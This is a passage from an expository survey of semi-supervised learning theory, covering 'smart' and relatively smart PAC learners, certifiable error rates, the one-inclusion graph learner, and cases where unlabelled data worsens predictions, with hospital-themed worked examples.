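The largest gains so far come from learners built for one particular marginal. Darnstädt and Simon (2011), in *Smart PAC-Learners*, asked whether a single supervised learner could nearly match each of these learners on the marginal it was built for. They called such a learner "smart".

Their comparison fixes the number of labels m and the error ε, and looks at how often each learner fails. For a marginal D, let δ*(D) be the lowest probability of an error above ε that a learner built for D can guarantee for every target. A smart learner L, which does not know D, should satisfy

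Pr[error of L > 2ε] ≤ c × δ*(D)

for every D and every target, where c is a small constant. L may therefore be twice as inaccurate and fail c times as often, but it gets no extra labels.

### A smart learner for most marginals

Darnstädt and Simon came close to this goal for any finite class on a finite set of inputs. Suppose first that an opponent draws the target rule from a prior distribution that the learner knows. Once it has the labels, the learner discards every rule that contradicts them and draws one of the remaining rules at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.

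To see why, let g be the rule that the best learner for D would return on the same sample, and let p be the probability, given the labels, that the target is more than ε away from g. Given the labels, the learner's random rule has the same distribution as the target, so it is also more than ε away from g with probability p. If both are within ε of g, they are within 2ε of each other by the triangle inequality. The random rule's error therefore exceeds 2ε with probability at most 2p. This bound holds for every D, even though the learner never uses D.

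A PAC learner has no prior and must succeed for every target. By the minimax theorem, if a learner that knows the prior can keep its average loss below some value, whatever the prior is, then some randomised learner can do so for every target without a prior. The theorem requires a single loss for each pair of learner and target, so Darnstädt and Simon divide the learner's failure probability by δ*(D) and average this ratio over marginals, using weights chosen in advance. The random rule keeps the ratio at 2 or below on every marginal, so some single learner has an average ratio of at most 2 for every target.

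By Markov's inequality, the ratio can reach 20 only on marginals that make up at most a tenth of the total weight. Marginals where δ*(D) is positive but tiny may add an arbitrarily small amount to this tenth. The exceptions may differ from one target to the next. The proof shows that such a learner exists, but not how it works.

The argument does not cover all marginals at once, because the opponent could choose the marginal and the target together. In the example of the hospital with a million genetic markers, the opponent could pick a marker at random and make it both common and the cause of the disease. The inputs would then be evidence about the target, and the right way to draw a rule would depend on D. As the coordinate rules showed, some exceptions are unavoidable.

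### Marginals that a sample cannot tell apart

According to Dughmi and Pour, these exceptions all arise because a method built for one marginal may fail badly on another, and the unlabelled sample may be too small to show which of the two it came from.

In the genetic marker example, a hospital that knows the marker frequencies and has five test results only has to choose between the common marker and the rule that labels everyone 0. If the hospital only suspects that the frequencies are as described, it can check them against patient records. This matters because if a second common marker existed and caused the disease, the method would be wrong about half of all new patients. Forty records would be enough to rule out a second common marker, but five would not, because such a marker would appear in three or fewer of the five 81% of the time, and about ten of the rare markers will appear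 in three or more by chance.

Dughmi and Pour make this precise with a certifier, a procedure that computes an upper bound on a learner's error from unlabelled points. Let err(A, D, m) be the average error of learner A with m labelled examples from D, for whichever target in the class is worst. A certifier C for A takes m unlabelled points and returns a number between 0 and 1. It is sound if

E[C(x₁, …, x_m)] ≥ err(A, D′, m), where x₁, …, x_m ~ D′,

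for every marginal D′ and every m. A certifier that always returns 1 is sound but useless. The inequality concerns averages, so a sound certifier may sometimes return a number that is too low.

An error rate r(D, m) is certifiable if, for every D, there are a learner A built for D and a sound certifier C for A such that

E[C(x₁, …, x_m)] ≤ r(D, m), where x₁, …, x_m ~ D,

for every m. The learner may suit D alone, but its certifier has to be sound on all marginals. If m points cannot distinguish D from a marginal where A does badly, the certifier must return a high number on D as well.

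A supervised learner L is relatively smart if it can compete with every certifiable rate. This means that there are a constant α and a function σ such that

err(L, D, σ(m, η)) ≤ α × r(D, m) + η

for every certifiable rate r, every marginal D, every m and every η between 0 and 1. The function σ gives the number of labels that L needs to compete with a specialist that has m.

### Learning from one label, certifying from a hundred points

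In one of Dughmi and Pour's examples, there are n possible inputs, and each rule in the class gives almost all of them the same label. Let n be 10,000, and let the class contain every rule that gives one of the two labels to at most 100 inputs. For every input, the learner predicts the label that is most common in its sample.

Under the uniform distribution, one label is enough, because it is the majority label with probability at least 99%, and the learner's error is then at most 1%. Otherwise the error may be 99%, so the average error is about 2%. With three labels, the average falls to 1.03%.

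The same learner has an error of 50%, however many labels it has, if the inputs come from only 200 of the points and half of these have the minority label. Ten unlabelled points from such a set contain no repeats 80% of the time, and without a repeat they look just like ten points from the full 10,000. The error bound that a sound certifier returns must average at least 50% on the small sets. Even if it returns 100% whenever there is a repeat, it must return at least 37% on average when there is none. Ten points from the uniform distribution almost never contain a repeat, so the average bound there is also at least about 37%, although the true error is about 1%.

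Larger samples reveal this marginal but not subtler ones. Suppose an extra 4% of the probability falls on 100 unknown points, all with the minority label. The learner's error is then about 5%. In a sample of 50 points, two of the extra draws land on the same point only about 2% of the time, and otherwise nothing distinguishes them from uniform draws. No certifier can therefore average much less than 3% on 50 uniform points. According to Dughmi and Pour, certification becomes possible at a sample size of order √n, which is 100 here.

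Their certifier tests whether the sample looks uniform by counting pairs of equal points. Two draws coincide with probability 1/n under the uniform distribution, and more often under any other distribution on the same n points. If the sample passes, the certifier returns a small bound, and otherwise it returns 1. Soundness then depends on how far the true marginal is from uniform:

- If it is close to uniform, the majority learner's error is small, so the small bound is correct whether or not the sample passes.
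- If it is far from uniform, the sample almost always fails. The certifier's average is then close to 1, and the majority learner's error is never above 3/4 at these sample sizes.

The figure of 100 is a minimum. The test needs on the order of √n/ξ² points to detect that a fraction ξ of the probability is out of place. Ignoring constants, this is 10,000 points for ξ = 10%. The formal theorems therefore concern very large n, where the required number grows only slightly faster than √n.

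### Squaring the number of labels is enough

Dughmi and Pour's main positive result is about the one-inclusion graph learner, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. This learner pools its labelled inputs with the input whose label it has to predict. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the labellings of the pool that the class allows, with an edge between any two that differ on exactly one point. If the class consists of thresholds and the pool is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, there are six such labellings, and the graph is a path from 00000 to 11111.

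If four known labels leave the fifth open, two labellings fit, and an edge joins them. The learner gives every edge a direction in advance and predicts the label from the labelling that the arrow points to. When each of the five points takes a turn as the one without a label, the learner makes one mistake for each arrow that leads away from the true labelling. It therefore chooses directions that minimise the largest number of arrows leaving any one labelling. On the path, it can point every arrow the same way, so at most one arrow leaves each labelling. The learner then makes at most one mistake in five turns, so its average error after four random labels is at most 1/5.

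For every class, this learner satisfies

err(L, D, em²/η) ≤ e × r(D, m) + η, where e ≈ 2.72.

The proof relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that repeats are rare in a sample much smaller than the square root of the population:

1. Draw a set S of M = cm² points from D, for a large constant c. A random selection of m different points from S is simply a sample of m points from D.
2. Compare this with m draws from the uniform distribution on S. The two differ only if the draws from S include a repeat. For m = 100 and M = 1,000,000, the probability of this is 0.5%.
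3. The certifier's average on the uniform distribution over S is therefore at most 0.5 percentage points higher than its average on D. Because the certifier is sound there too, the specialist's error on S is no higher than this.
4. The one-inclusion graph learner, given the labels of all but one point of S, is within a factor of e of the best learner for S. The factor arises because M − 1 draws from S miss any given point with probability at least 1/e.

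In 2013, Darnstädt and colleagues found gains from unlabelled data that no finite number of labels could match. By this theorem, such gains are not certifiable. For certifiable gains, the number of labels is finite but still very large. The formula gives 2.7 million for m = 100 and η = 0.01.

### Why far fewer labels are not enough

In the example with 10,000 points, a consistent learner with fewer than 100 labels can be wrong on 98% of the inputs. It may return the rule that gives the majority label only to the points with that label in its sample, and the minority label to every other point. This rule is in the class because it gives the majority label to fewer than 100 points.

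Dughmi and Pour widen this gap by letting the number of minority points grow almost as fast as n, for instance as n^0.99. Slightly more than √n points are still enough to certify a small error for the majority learner. But any set with fewer than n^0.99 points is shattered, so ERM and the one-inclusion graph learner need almost n labels.

Other supervised learners could avoid this problem by predicting the majority label. To make every supervised learner fail, Dughmi and Pour construct a second class from a very large collection of n-point sets. The sets overlap very little and all lie in a domain of, say, n^1.01 points. Each set S has its own rule, which labels the points in S by coin flips and all points outside S as 1.

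A learner that knows the inputs are uniform on S needs to consider only three rules, the rule for S and the two constant rules, because every other rule in the class gives label 1 to almost all of S. A test for uniformity on S can certify that this learner's error is low, using slightly more than √n unlabelled points. A supervised learner does not know S, and its sample is consistent with a vast number of possible sets. Among the rules for those sets, all labellings of the sample and the next input are about equally common, so the learner can only guess the next label until it has almost n labels. That is nearly the square of the number of points the first learner needs.

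### Consistent learners and the semi-supervised alternative

The 2026 paper left open whether ERM is relatively smart, but there was reason to doubt it. In one example, there are 1,000 points, each rule gives label 1 to at most one of them, and the target labels them all 0. If each point's label is hidden in turn, an ERM learner may predict 1 for the hidden label every time, making 1,000 errors. The one-inclusion graph learner would make at most one error.

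In a September 2026 sequel, Dughmi and Pour proved that every proper consistent learner is relatively smart, again using on the order of m² labels. The unlucky learner does much better when it must return one rule for all new inputs, because no rule in the class can give label 1 to more than one point.

The proof again takes a random set S of order m² points. If a specialist with m labels has a small error γ on S, then the class has at most about 2^m rules that are pairwise more than 4γ apart on S. This follows from the counting argument behind Kulkarni's lower bound, since m labels allow at most 2^m different outputs. The class therefore has a cover of about 2^m rules, meaning that every rule in the class is close to one of them on S. The proof then splits S at random into a training half and a test half. By a union bound, each rule in the cover makes similar numbers of mistakes on both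 halves. Any rule that fits the training half is close to a rule in the cover, so it also makes few mistakes on the test half. GPT-5.6 Pro first proved a version with an extra factor of log(1/η), and further exchanges with it led to the final proof.

The sequel also shows that a semi-supervised learner needs no extra labels at all. For each new input, it does the following:

1. It pools the new input with its m labelled inputs and all its unlabelled points.
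2. It finds the learner that would have the lowest worst-case error if the inputs came uniformly from this pool and m of them had labels.
3. It runs that learner on its own m labels and uses the prediction for the new input.

The uniform distribution on the pool replaces D. By the birthday argument, a certifier with m points can hardly distinguish the two distributions. The size of the unlabelled sample depends only on m and η, as *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* requires for a fair comparison.

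The guarantees for m = 100 and η = 0.01, with r for the certifiable rate, are as follows:

| Learner | Labels | Unlabelled points | Average error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-inclusion graph | 2.7 million | none | 2.72r + 0.01 |
| Any proper consistent learner | 261 million | none | 128r + 0.01 |
| Semi-supervised | 100 | 2.02 million | r + 0.01 |

The factor of 128 makes the second guarantee vacuous unless the certifiable rate is below about 0.8%. The third is much stronger because it needs unlabelled points in place of millions of labels and comes within one percentage point of the certifiable rate.

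### The computational cost of saving labels

The semi-supervised learner has to find an optimal strategy for its pool, and no efficient general method for this is known. ERM is often much easier to run, so Dughmi and Pour ask whether a learner could achieve the same saving if it could access the class only through an ERM oracle. The learner can send the oracle any set of labelled points, and the oracle returns a rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

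They prove that a learner with substantially fewer than m² labels cannot be relatively smart for every class if it makes only polynomially many calls. This holds even if the learner knows the marginal exactly, so extra unlabelled points cannot help.

The proof starts with the lopsided class, in which every rule gives one label to at most M of n points, and adds a secret rule f that labels the points by coin flips. A learner that is given f needs few labels to choose among f and the two constant rules. A learner that is not given f must get the oracle to return it. The oracle breaks ties in favour of lopsided rules, so it returns f only if f makes fewer mistakes on the query than every lopsided rule.

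Few labellings can beat the lopsided class on any given query. If two labellings f and f′ agree on at most M points, we can construct two rules that copy them where they agree. Elsewhere, one rule always gives label 0 and the other always gives label 1. Both rules are lopsided, and together they make exactly as many mistakes on any query as f and f′ do, so at least one of f and f′ fails to beat the lopsided class. Any two labellings that the same query could reveal must therefore agree on more than M points, so a query can reveal only a tiny fraction of all labellings. With a million points, M = 100,000 and 50,000 known labels, the probability that a single query reveals f is below e^(−1,300).

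This result limits general-purpose methods, but a particular class could still have an efficient algorithm that uses the structure of its rules. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, learners that combine the outputs of several ERM runs achieve the optimal order of label complexity.

### Certification depends on which marginals are possible

If the hospital knows in advance that exactly one marker is common, the certifier only has to check whether the suspected marker is the common one. Without this restriction, it would also have to consider a second common marker. Suppose the certifier returns 3% if the suspected marker appears in at least one of five records, and 100% otherwise. A common marker appears at least once with probability 97%, and a rare one with probability 5%. The certifier is therefore sound for this family with five records, and if the suspicion is correct, it returns about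 6% on average.

Easier certification raises the standard that a relatively smart learner has to meet. One example is the family whose only marginals are the uniform distributions on the sets from the proof for all supervised learners. These sets overlap so little that a few points inside a set S certify that S is the right one. Learning without knowing S in advance still takes almost n labels, and Dughmi and Pour prove that no learner is relatively smart for this family. If all marginals are possible, certification is harder and a relatively smart learner exists. Adding marginals can therefore make it easier to be relatively smart, although it never makes ordinary PAC learning easier.

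Other families have relatively smart learners, but the standard learners are not among them. In one example, every input carries a tag naming its marginal, so a learner can identify the marginal from a single input and use the specialist for it. ERM and the one-inclusion graph learner do not use the tags and are not relatively smart.

### Should an uncertifiable gain count?

Dughmi and Pour call a guarantee "arguably non-actionable" if unlabelled data cannot certify it. A hospital that has to choose a method before it pays for labels would have no evidence that the favourable marginal is the true one. If it chose the specialist's method anyway, it would be betting that this marginal is the true one, and the method's low error there would not make that more likely.

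However, the PAC model does not require such evidence. Darnstädt and colleagues point out that a PAC learner can succeed without being able to observe that its rule is accurate. On this view, the gain is real whenever the error is low. The hospital may also know the marginal from another source, such as a national registry of marker frequencies, in which case it does not need a certificate from its own sample.

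Labels can also confirm a low error, but confirming an error below 1% takes about 300 of them, while the hospital can learn with only five. Testable learning, which Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan introduced in 2023, allows this kind of check by pairing a learner with a tester that accepts or rejects the sample. The tester must accept if the marginal has some assumed property, and the learner must perform well whenever the tester accepts. Most of this research concerns efficient algorithms for noisy labels, because in the realisable setting a tester with access to labels can measure the learner's error directly.

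Certifiability is the better standard for choosing a method from a sample alone, but Dughmi and Pour's definition is stricter than many applications require because it gives the certifier only as many unlabelled points as the specialist has labels. The gain from the common marker therefore does not count at five labels, although a hospital with five test results could easily have the 40 records needed to check the frequencies. Dughmi and Pour's semi-supervised learner would benefit from such records even though the benchmark excludes them. For m = 5 and η = 0.01, the learner pools 6,000 unlabelled records, which would make the common marker obvious.

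A certificate also depends on the hypothesis class. In the example with 10,000 points, the certifier relies on the assumption that at most 100 points have the minority label. If 3,000 points had that label, the inputs would still pass the uniformity test, but the majority learner's error would be at least 30%.

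## How unlabelled data can make predictions worse

A semi-supervised learner can always ignore its unlabelled points, so no theorem can show that they harm every learner. Ben-David and colleagues ask whether unlabelled points can harm commonly used methods. The fair comparison is between each method and a version of it trained only on the labelled points. For example, unlabelled points make predictions worse if a classifier trained on 100 tested patients is wrong about 20% of new patients, and adding thousands of untested patients to the training data raises this to 50%.

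Researchers have known for decades of cases where unlabelled data makes predictions worse. *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2016) cites David Elworthy's 1994 work on part-of-speech tagging as an example of unlabelled data both helping and hurting.

### Boundaries that avoid dense regions

Ben-David and colleagues show that placing the boundary where inputs are sparse can fail even when each label's inputs form a single cluster.

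In the first example, the two labels are equally common, and their inputs follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2. The best cutoff is at 1, with an error of 15.9%. But the curves overlap so much that their sum has only one peak, also at 1, so a learner that avoids placing its cutoff in dense regions moves it away from the best position. The density at 0 or 2 is only 6% lower than at 1, but a cutoff at either point has an error of 26.1%. Further out, the density keeps falling and the error approaches 50%, because the rule gives almost every input the same label.

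These are the protein curves from the hospital's mixture example, shifted by four units. In that example, a learner that assumed two bell curves could find the best boundary without any labels. The same unlabelled data misleads this learner because this learner makes a different assumption about how the labels relate to the data.

The second example has two peaks with a dip between them. One curve is centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and the other on 4 with standard deviation 2. The best cutoff is at about 1.66, where the curves cross, but the density between the peaks is lowest at about 2.36. If the two labels are equally common, the error is 8.5% at the best cutoff and 10.7% at the dip. (Ben-David and colleagues report 0.17 and 0.21, which appear to be the error rates of the two classes added together.) A supervised learner approaches 8.5% as it gets more labels, whereas a learner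 that always cuts at the dip stays at 10.7%.

The error can also nearly double. Suppose that, over an overlap of width w, the density of one label falls linearly to zero with slope −1, while that of the other rises linearly from zero with slope 1 − s, for a small positive s. The total density falls slightly across the overlap, so it is lowest at the far end, where the first label disappears. A cutoff there mislabels every input in the overlap with the second label, for an error of (1 − s)w²/2. The best cutoff is where the two lines cross, and its error is smaller by a factor of 2 − s.

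### Discarding the right rule

Balcan and Blum's compatibility scores allow a learner to discard implausible rules before it sees any labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the learner can discard too many. If the retained rules do not contain an ε-cover of the whole class, some rule h in the class is more than ε away from every retained rule. If h is the target, the learner's error exceeds ε, however many labels it gets.

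For instance, suppose a learner sees the inputs from the first example and keeps only cutoffs below 0 or above 2. If the true cutoff is 1 and the labels have no noise, every rule it keeps misclassifies at least 23.9% of inputs. Even a million labels would not bring the error below that, whereas ordinary empirical risk minimisation would get below 4% with 100 labels.

In the proof, any rule in the class can be the target, whereas a compatibility assumption excludes some of these rules. Ben-David and colleagues object that the learner cannot verify that assumption. Unlabelled points alone cannot verify it, but labels can provide a check. In this example, every retained cutoff would probably get about 24 or more of 100 labels wrong, while some discarded cutoff would fit them all. A learner that notices this can bring the discarded rules back. Balcan and Blum's merged ranking has the same effect,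 using a few extra labels.

### Fitting the inputs at the expense of the labels

A generative classifier models how the inputs with each label arise, and predicts whichever label is more probable for a new input. Because the model also predicts how often each input should occur, unlabelled points can help fit it. But Cozman and colleagues (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, show that unlabelled points can also increase the error, even when more labelled data would reduce it. They trace the problem to bias, which unlabelled data can increase.

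The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. If a fraction λ of a large sample has labels, the method in effect maximises

λ E[ln p(x, y)] + (1 − λ) E[ln p(x)],

where p is the probability under the model. If the model is correct, the true parameters maximise both terms. If it is wrong, the two terms may favour different parameters, and every additional unlabelled point gives more weight to the second term, which ignores the labels.

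For example, suppose half of all patients have a disease. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. Half of the patients in each group have an allergy, which always causes a rash and sneezing. The hospital uses a naive Bayes model, which assumes that symptoms are independent among patients with the same label, but the rash and sneezing are not.

With 100 test results and no other data, the false assumption does little harm. In the fitted model, fever is much more common among the ill than among the healthy, and the other two symptoms are about equally common in both groups. The model's predictions are therefore based on fever, and its error is 20%, the best possible.

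The hospital then adds 9,900 untested patients. The model cannot represent a link between rash and sneezing within a group, but it can account for the link by making one group allergic and the other not. In the best fit, rash and sneezing each occur in 99.5% of the "ill" patients and 0.5% of the "healthy" ones, or the other way round, while fever occurs in about half of each group. The predictions now depend on whether a patient has the allergy, and the error is 50%.

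The new fit lowers the log-likelihood of the 100 test results by about 410, but raises that of the untested patients by about 6,760. In large samples, the fit that matches the labels has the higher total likelihood only if more than a third of the patients have test results. More unlabelled data cannot correct the mistake, but the hospital could correct it by improving the model. If it merged rash and sneezing into one symptom, the independence assumption would be true, and the same fit would suit both the labelled and the unlabelled data.

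### When the inputs cause the label

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues propose a general reason why the inputs sometimes carry no information about the labelling. They assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs.

Suppose that a high protein level causes an illness. A change in diet could then make high levels more common without changing the risk at any given level. Knowing how common each level is therefore tells the hospital nothing about the risk. If the illness causes the high level instead, the distribution of levels is a mixture of those in ill and healthy patients. By Bayes' rule, the probability of illness at level x is

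P(ill | x) = P(ill) p(x | ill) / p(x),

which depends on the same ingredients as the distribution p(x). A second hump in that distribution may then reveal the ill patients. Schölkopf and colleagues give handwriting as another example: the intention to write a 7 causes the image, so a learner that recognises digits is inferring a cause from its effect.

They tested the idea by sorting datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction. In eight benchmark problems with 100 labelled points each, semi-supervised methods helped in most of the problems where the label caused some of the inputs or shared a cause with them, but gave no significant improvement in the only problem where the inputs caused the label. In 26 other datasets, self-training reduced the error in several where the label caused some of the inputs or shared a cause with them, but did not significantly reduce it in the three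 where the inputs caused the label.

In their third comparison, on numerical predictions, unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets where the target caused the inputs (p = 0.0156), but made little difference overall in the nine where the inputs caused the target (p = 0.6523). With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value the test can give. However, a high p-value in nine datasets does not prove there is no effect, and the test did not compare the two groups directly. Schölkopf and colleagues describe their sorting of the classification problems as subjective and the whole analysis as preliminary. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports the same pattern in language tasks, based on a decipherment experiment and a review of published results.

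*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) restates the conclusion strongly, saying that semi-supervised learning should be "impossible" when the inputs cause the label. The hospital with a million genetic markers is a counterexample. The markers cause the disease, and their frequencies don't show which one is responsible. Yet 40 untested patients reduced the number of labels needed from 11 to five, because the error also depends on how common the inputs are.

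The argument is more convincing as a warning about methods that look for clusters or gaps. If the inputs cause the label, we have no particular reason to expect the label to change at a gap. Mey and Loog note that doctors often know which features are causes and which are symptoms, and describe a 2019 method by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues that draws on this knowledge and uses unlabelled data only for the symptoms.

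### Learning from wrong pseudo-labels

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions for unlabelled points, called pseudo-labels. Wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce the model's mistakes, and recent experiments show that this is still a problem with modern image models.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, compared training on labels alone with several semi-supervised methods. They used six image datasets, each with two different numbers of labels, and started from two models, CLIP and DINOv2, that had already learned from huge image collections. The average accuracies below are for LoRA, a technique that adjusts a model by training a small number of added weights:

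| Training method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| FlexMatch | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| FineSSL | 53.9% | 49.8% |
| Plain self-training | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| Self-training with pooled pseudo-labels | 60.5% | 61.2% |

With DINOv2, all four established methods and plain self-training did worse on average than training on labels alone, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On satellite images with two labels per class, SoftMatch raised DINOv2's accuracy from 63.1% to 79.5%. On a task of judging distances in driving scenes, with 40 labelled images and more than 5,000 unlabelled ones, it lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 27.9% in a separate test. When SoftMatch started from the model trained on labels, accuracy fell only to 50.1%.

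The last row of the table shows that the harm came from how the methods used the additional unlabelled images for the task, not from the images themselves. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on the labels, had them vote on every unlabelled image, and used the votes as pseudo-labels. The models made different mistakes, so the votes were more reliable than any one model's predictions. The labels-only results also benefited from unlabelled data, because DINOv2 learned its features from images without labels.

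Self-training can help at first but do harm if it continues for too long. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyses repeated self-training in linear regression and finds that each round removes some noise but also some of the signal. For example, suppose that the signal and the noise start at the same size, that the initial squared error is 1 and comes entirely from noise, and that each round keeps 90% of the signal and 60% of the noise. The error falls to 0.37 after one round and 0.12 after three, then rises to 0.17 after five because losing more signal adds more error than reducing the noise removes.

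In reinforcement learning, a model can use its own answers as pseudo-labels when correct answers are missing, but wrong pseudo-labels can make training collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies them as the main cause of such collapses. When only a limited number of correct labels were available, using them to replace the pseudo-labels that most distorted the learning signal led to strong gains, while training still collapsed under other ways of choosing which to correct.

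A common safeguard is to use only the model's most confident predictions. *C-Score* (2026) warns that confidence can become unreliable when the unlabelled data come from a different source than the labelled examples. The PAC results do not cover this case, because they assume a single marginal distribution.

Unlabelled data from irrelevant classes may be less harmful than earlier tests suggested. Researchers often kept the size of the unlabelled set fixed while raising the share of irrelevant classes, which also removed relevant data. For example, replacing half of 1,000 chest scans with scans of other organs removes 500 useful scans. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) kept the relevant data constant and found that irrelevant classes did not necessarily reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it.

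### Checking on held-out labels

An obvious defence is to set some labels aside, test both versions of a method on them, and keep the better one. This works well if the harm is large. In the allergy example, the two versions disagree about half of all patients, and the labels-only version is correct for about 80% of those. About 15 held-out test results would usually be enough to reject the version that follows the allergy.

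Small harms are much harder to detect. In the second bell-curve example, the cutoffs at 1.66 and 2.36 disagree on only 6% of inputs, and the better one classifies about two thirds of those correctly. Choosing correctly between them with 95% confidence takes more than 300 labels, which a hospital with few labels would rather use for training.

Zhang and colleagues say a held-out set is often infeasible for this reason, and warn that published comparisons can be too optimistic if researchers tune their methods on labels that a real user would not have. They tuned their own methods with seven scores computed from unlabelled images, such as how well the predicted classes match clusters in the model's features. On average, the chosen settings gave an accuracy 2.6 percentage points below the best available, compared with 8.9 points for random settings. But these scores also rely on assumptions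 about the labels. In the allergy example, a score based on agreement with clusters would probably be higher for the wrong classifier.

### Methods that guarantee no harm

Krijthe and Loog ask whether a semi-supervised method can be safe without such a check. They call a method safe if its loss on the labelled and unlabelled points together never exceeds that of its supervised counterpart, whatever the true labels of the unlabelled points.

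They consider linear classifiers, which give each input a score and predict the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The training loss for a point with label y and score s is a function of ys, which is large when the score strongly supports the right label. For logistic regression and support vector machines, the loss never increases as ys grows. Krijthe and Loog prove that no safe method for such losses can ever improve on the supervised rule, provided that the supervised rule is the only one with the lowest loss on the labelled points:

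1. Suppose a semi-supervised method returns a different rule. Its loss on the labelled points is then higher than that of the supervised rule.
2. If the new rule gives an unlabelled point a higher score than the supervised rule did, let the point's true label be −1. If it gives a lower score, let the label be +1. Either way, the new rule's loss on this point is at least as high.
3. With these labels for all the unlabelled points, the new rule has a higher total loss.

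The argument is even simpler for the number of mistakes. If the supervised rule labels every unlabelled point correctly, any rule that predicts differently on one of them makes more mistakes on these points.

Safe improvements are sometimes possible with the quadratic loss, (1 − ys)², which also penalises scores that are too high. Suppose the supervised rule gives an unlabelled patient a score of 3. The loss is 4 if the true label is +1 and 16 if it is −1. Lowering the score to 2 reduces these losses to 1 and 9, so it helps whichever label is true. The loss on the labelled points rises, but a small enough change still lowers the total loss, because the supervised rule already minimises the labelled loss and small changes barely affect it.

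In this example, however, the patient's predicted label is still +1. Krijthe and Loog acknowledge that a lower quadratic loss may not mean fewer mistakes, although they report that methods of this kind have also improved accuracy in practice. They see a conflict with Ben-David and colleagues, who expected unlabelled data to help little without strong assumptions about the labels. But that claim was about how many labels are needed for a low error rate, and a guaranteed reduction in quadratic loss does not establish whether fewer would be enough.

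Other safe methods rely on assumptions. Yu-Feng Li and Zhi-Hua Zhou's safe support vector machine finds several boundaries that pass through sparse regions, and its guarantee holds if one of them gives the true labelling. Neither bell-curve example satisfies this condition. Krijthe and Loog suggest a weaker guarantee that requires an improvement only on average. They cite a related 2008 result by Nataliya Sokolovska and colleagues, who studied a form of logistic regression that uses unlabelled data. They proved that with large samples its estimates vary no more than those of the supervised version, even if the model is wrong. This does not rule out harm on a hospital's particular dataset.

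## Learning tasks that change the value of unlabelled data

The worst-case limit on unlabelled data applies when the learner gets labels for random inputs, may return any rule, and only has to predict the labels of new inputs. Unlabelled points can help much more if the learner must return a rule from the hypothesis class, must also classify slightly altered inputs correctly, or may choose which inputs to label.

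### Returning a rule from the class

With two labels, every learnable class can be learned by a proper learner, because empirical risk minimisation is proper and learns all such classes. This can fail with more labels, as *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) proves using a class in which every label but one identifies the rule that produced it.

In a small version of the example, there are 1,000 inputs, and each rule has its own set A of 500 inputs. The rule labels every input in A with the name of that set and every other input "blank", so a single label other than "blank" identifies the target. If all 60 labelled examples in a sample are blank, the learner can predict "blank" everywhere, with 95% confidence that its error is at most 5%.

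That prediction is not a rule in the class, so a proper learner cannot return it. It must give another label to 500 inputs, and it should choose ones that never occur. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the 500 points outside the target's set. After 50 labelled examples, a proper learner is still wrong on 47.5% of inputs on average, and it needs about 1,470 labelled examples to reach 5% error. Almost all of these labels are unnecessary, because the learner only needs to find out where inputs occur, and unlabelled points show this equally well. With unlabelled points, 60 labels would be enough to check that blank is the usual label. In the infinite version of the class, no number of labelled examples is enough for a proper learner.

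*Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2025) shows that knowing the marginal removes this obstacle in the realisable setting. The learner first runs the best available method, proper or not, to obtain a rule f. It then returns the rule in the class that is closest to f in disagreement distance. The target is also in the class, so the returned rule is at least as close to f as the target is. By the triangle inequality, its error is at most twice that of f. The paper calls such a learner optimal, meaning optimal up to this factor of 2.

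A second theorem shows that such a learner can use a form of regularisation. Ordinary regularisation gives each rule a penalty, for example for complexity, and returns the rule with the lowest penalty among those that fit the labels. Asilis and colleagues instead penalise probability distributions over rules. Their learner considers the distributions that give probability only to rules that fit the labels, finds the one with the lowest penalty, and draws a rule from it. The theorem requires the sets of inputs and labels to be finite, but they can be any finite size. It also requires a loss between 0 and 1 that obeys the triangle inequality. The average error is again at most twice the lowest possible.

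One suitable penalty is the relative entropy between a distribution and a fixed prior. The distribution with the lowest penalty is then the prior restricted to the rules that fit, as in the random rule of Darnstädt and Simon. When an opponent draws the target from the prior, this learner has at most twice the error of the best prediction. By the minimax theorem, a mixture of such learners does as well against every target. The published proof treats this mixture as the learner for a single averaged prior, which is wrong in general because conditioning on the labels changes the weights of the priors. The mixture is still a proper learner, and the rounding argument does not depend on treating it as the learner for a single prior.

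### How much the distribution is worth in the worst case

Asilis and colleagues also extend the worst-case limit from two labels to any set of labels and any loss between 0 and 1. Let m(ε, δ) be the label complexity of the best supervised learner, and m*(ε, δ) that of the best learner that knows the marginal. Each learner faces the marginal and target that are worst for it, and some rule in the class fits all the labels. Then

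m*(ε, δ) ≤ m(ε, δ) ≤ O(m*(ε/11, ε/11) × log(1/δ)).

The paper summarises this as a gap of at most a logarithmic factor. The formula also sets the known-distribution learner's target error 11 times lower, which increases the number of labels it needs by only a constant factor if label complexity grows in proportion to 1/ε. For average error, there is no logarithmic factor, because a supervised learner reaches error ε with as many labels as a known-distribution learner needs to reach ε/e, where e ≈ 2.72.

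The supervised learner in this theorem may be improper. Among proper learners the gap can be unbounded, as the infinite version of the blank-label class shows. Knowing the marginal therefore saves few labels in the worst case, but it can let a learner return a rule from the class when no number of labelled examples would be enough on its own.

### A question that the axioms do not settle

For some classes, the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) do not determine whether a proper supervised learner exists. Asilis and colleagues prove this with another version of the blank-label class, in which each rule labels a finite set of inputs "blank" and gives its own label to all the others.

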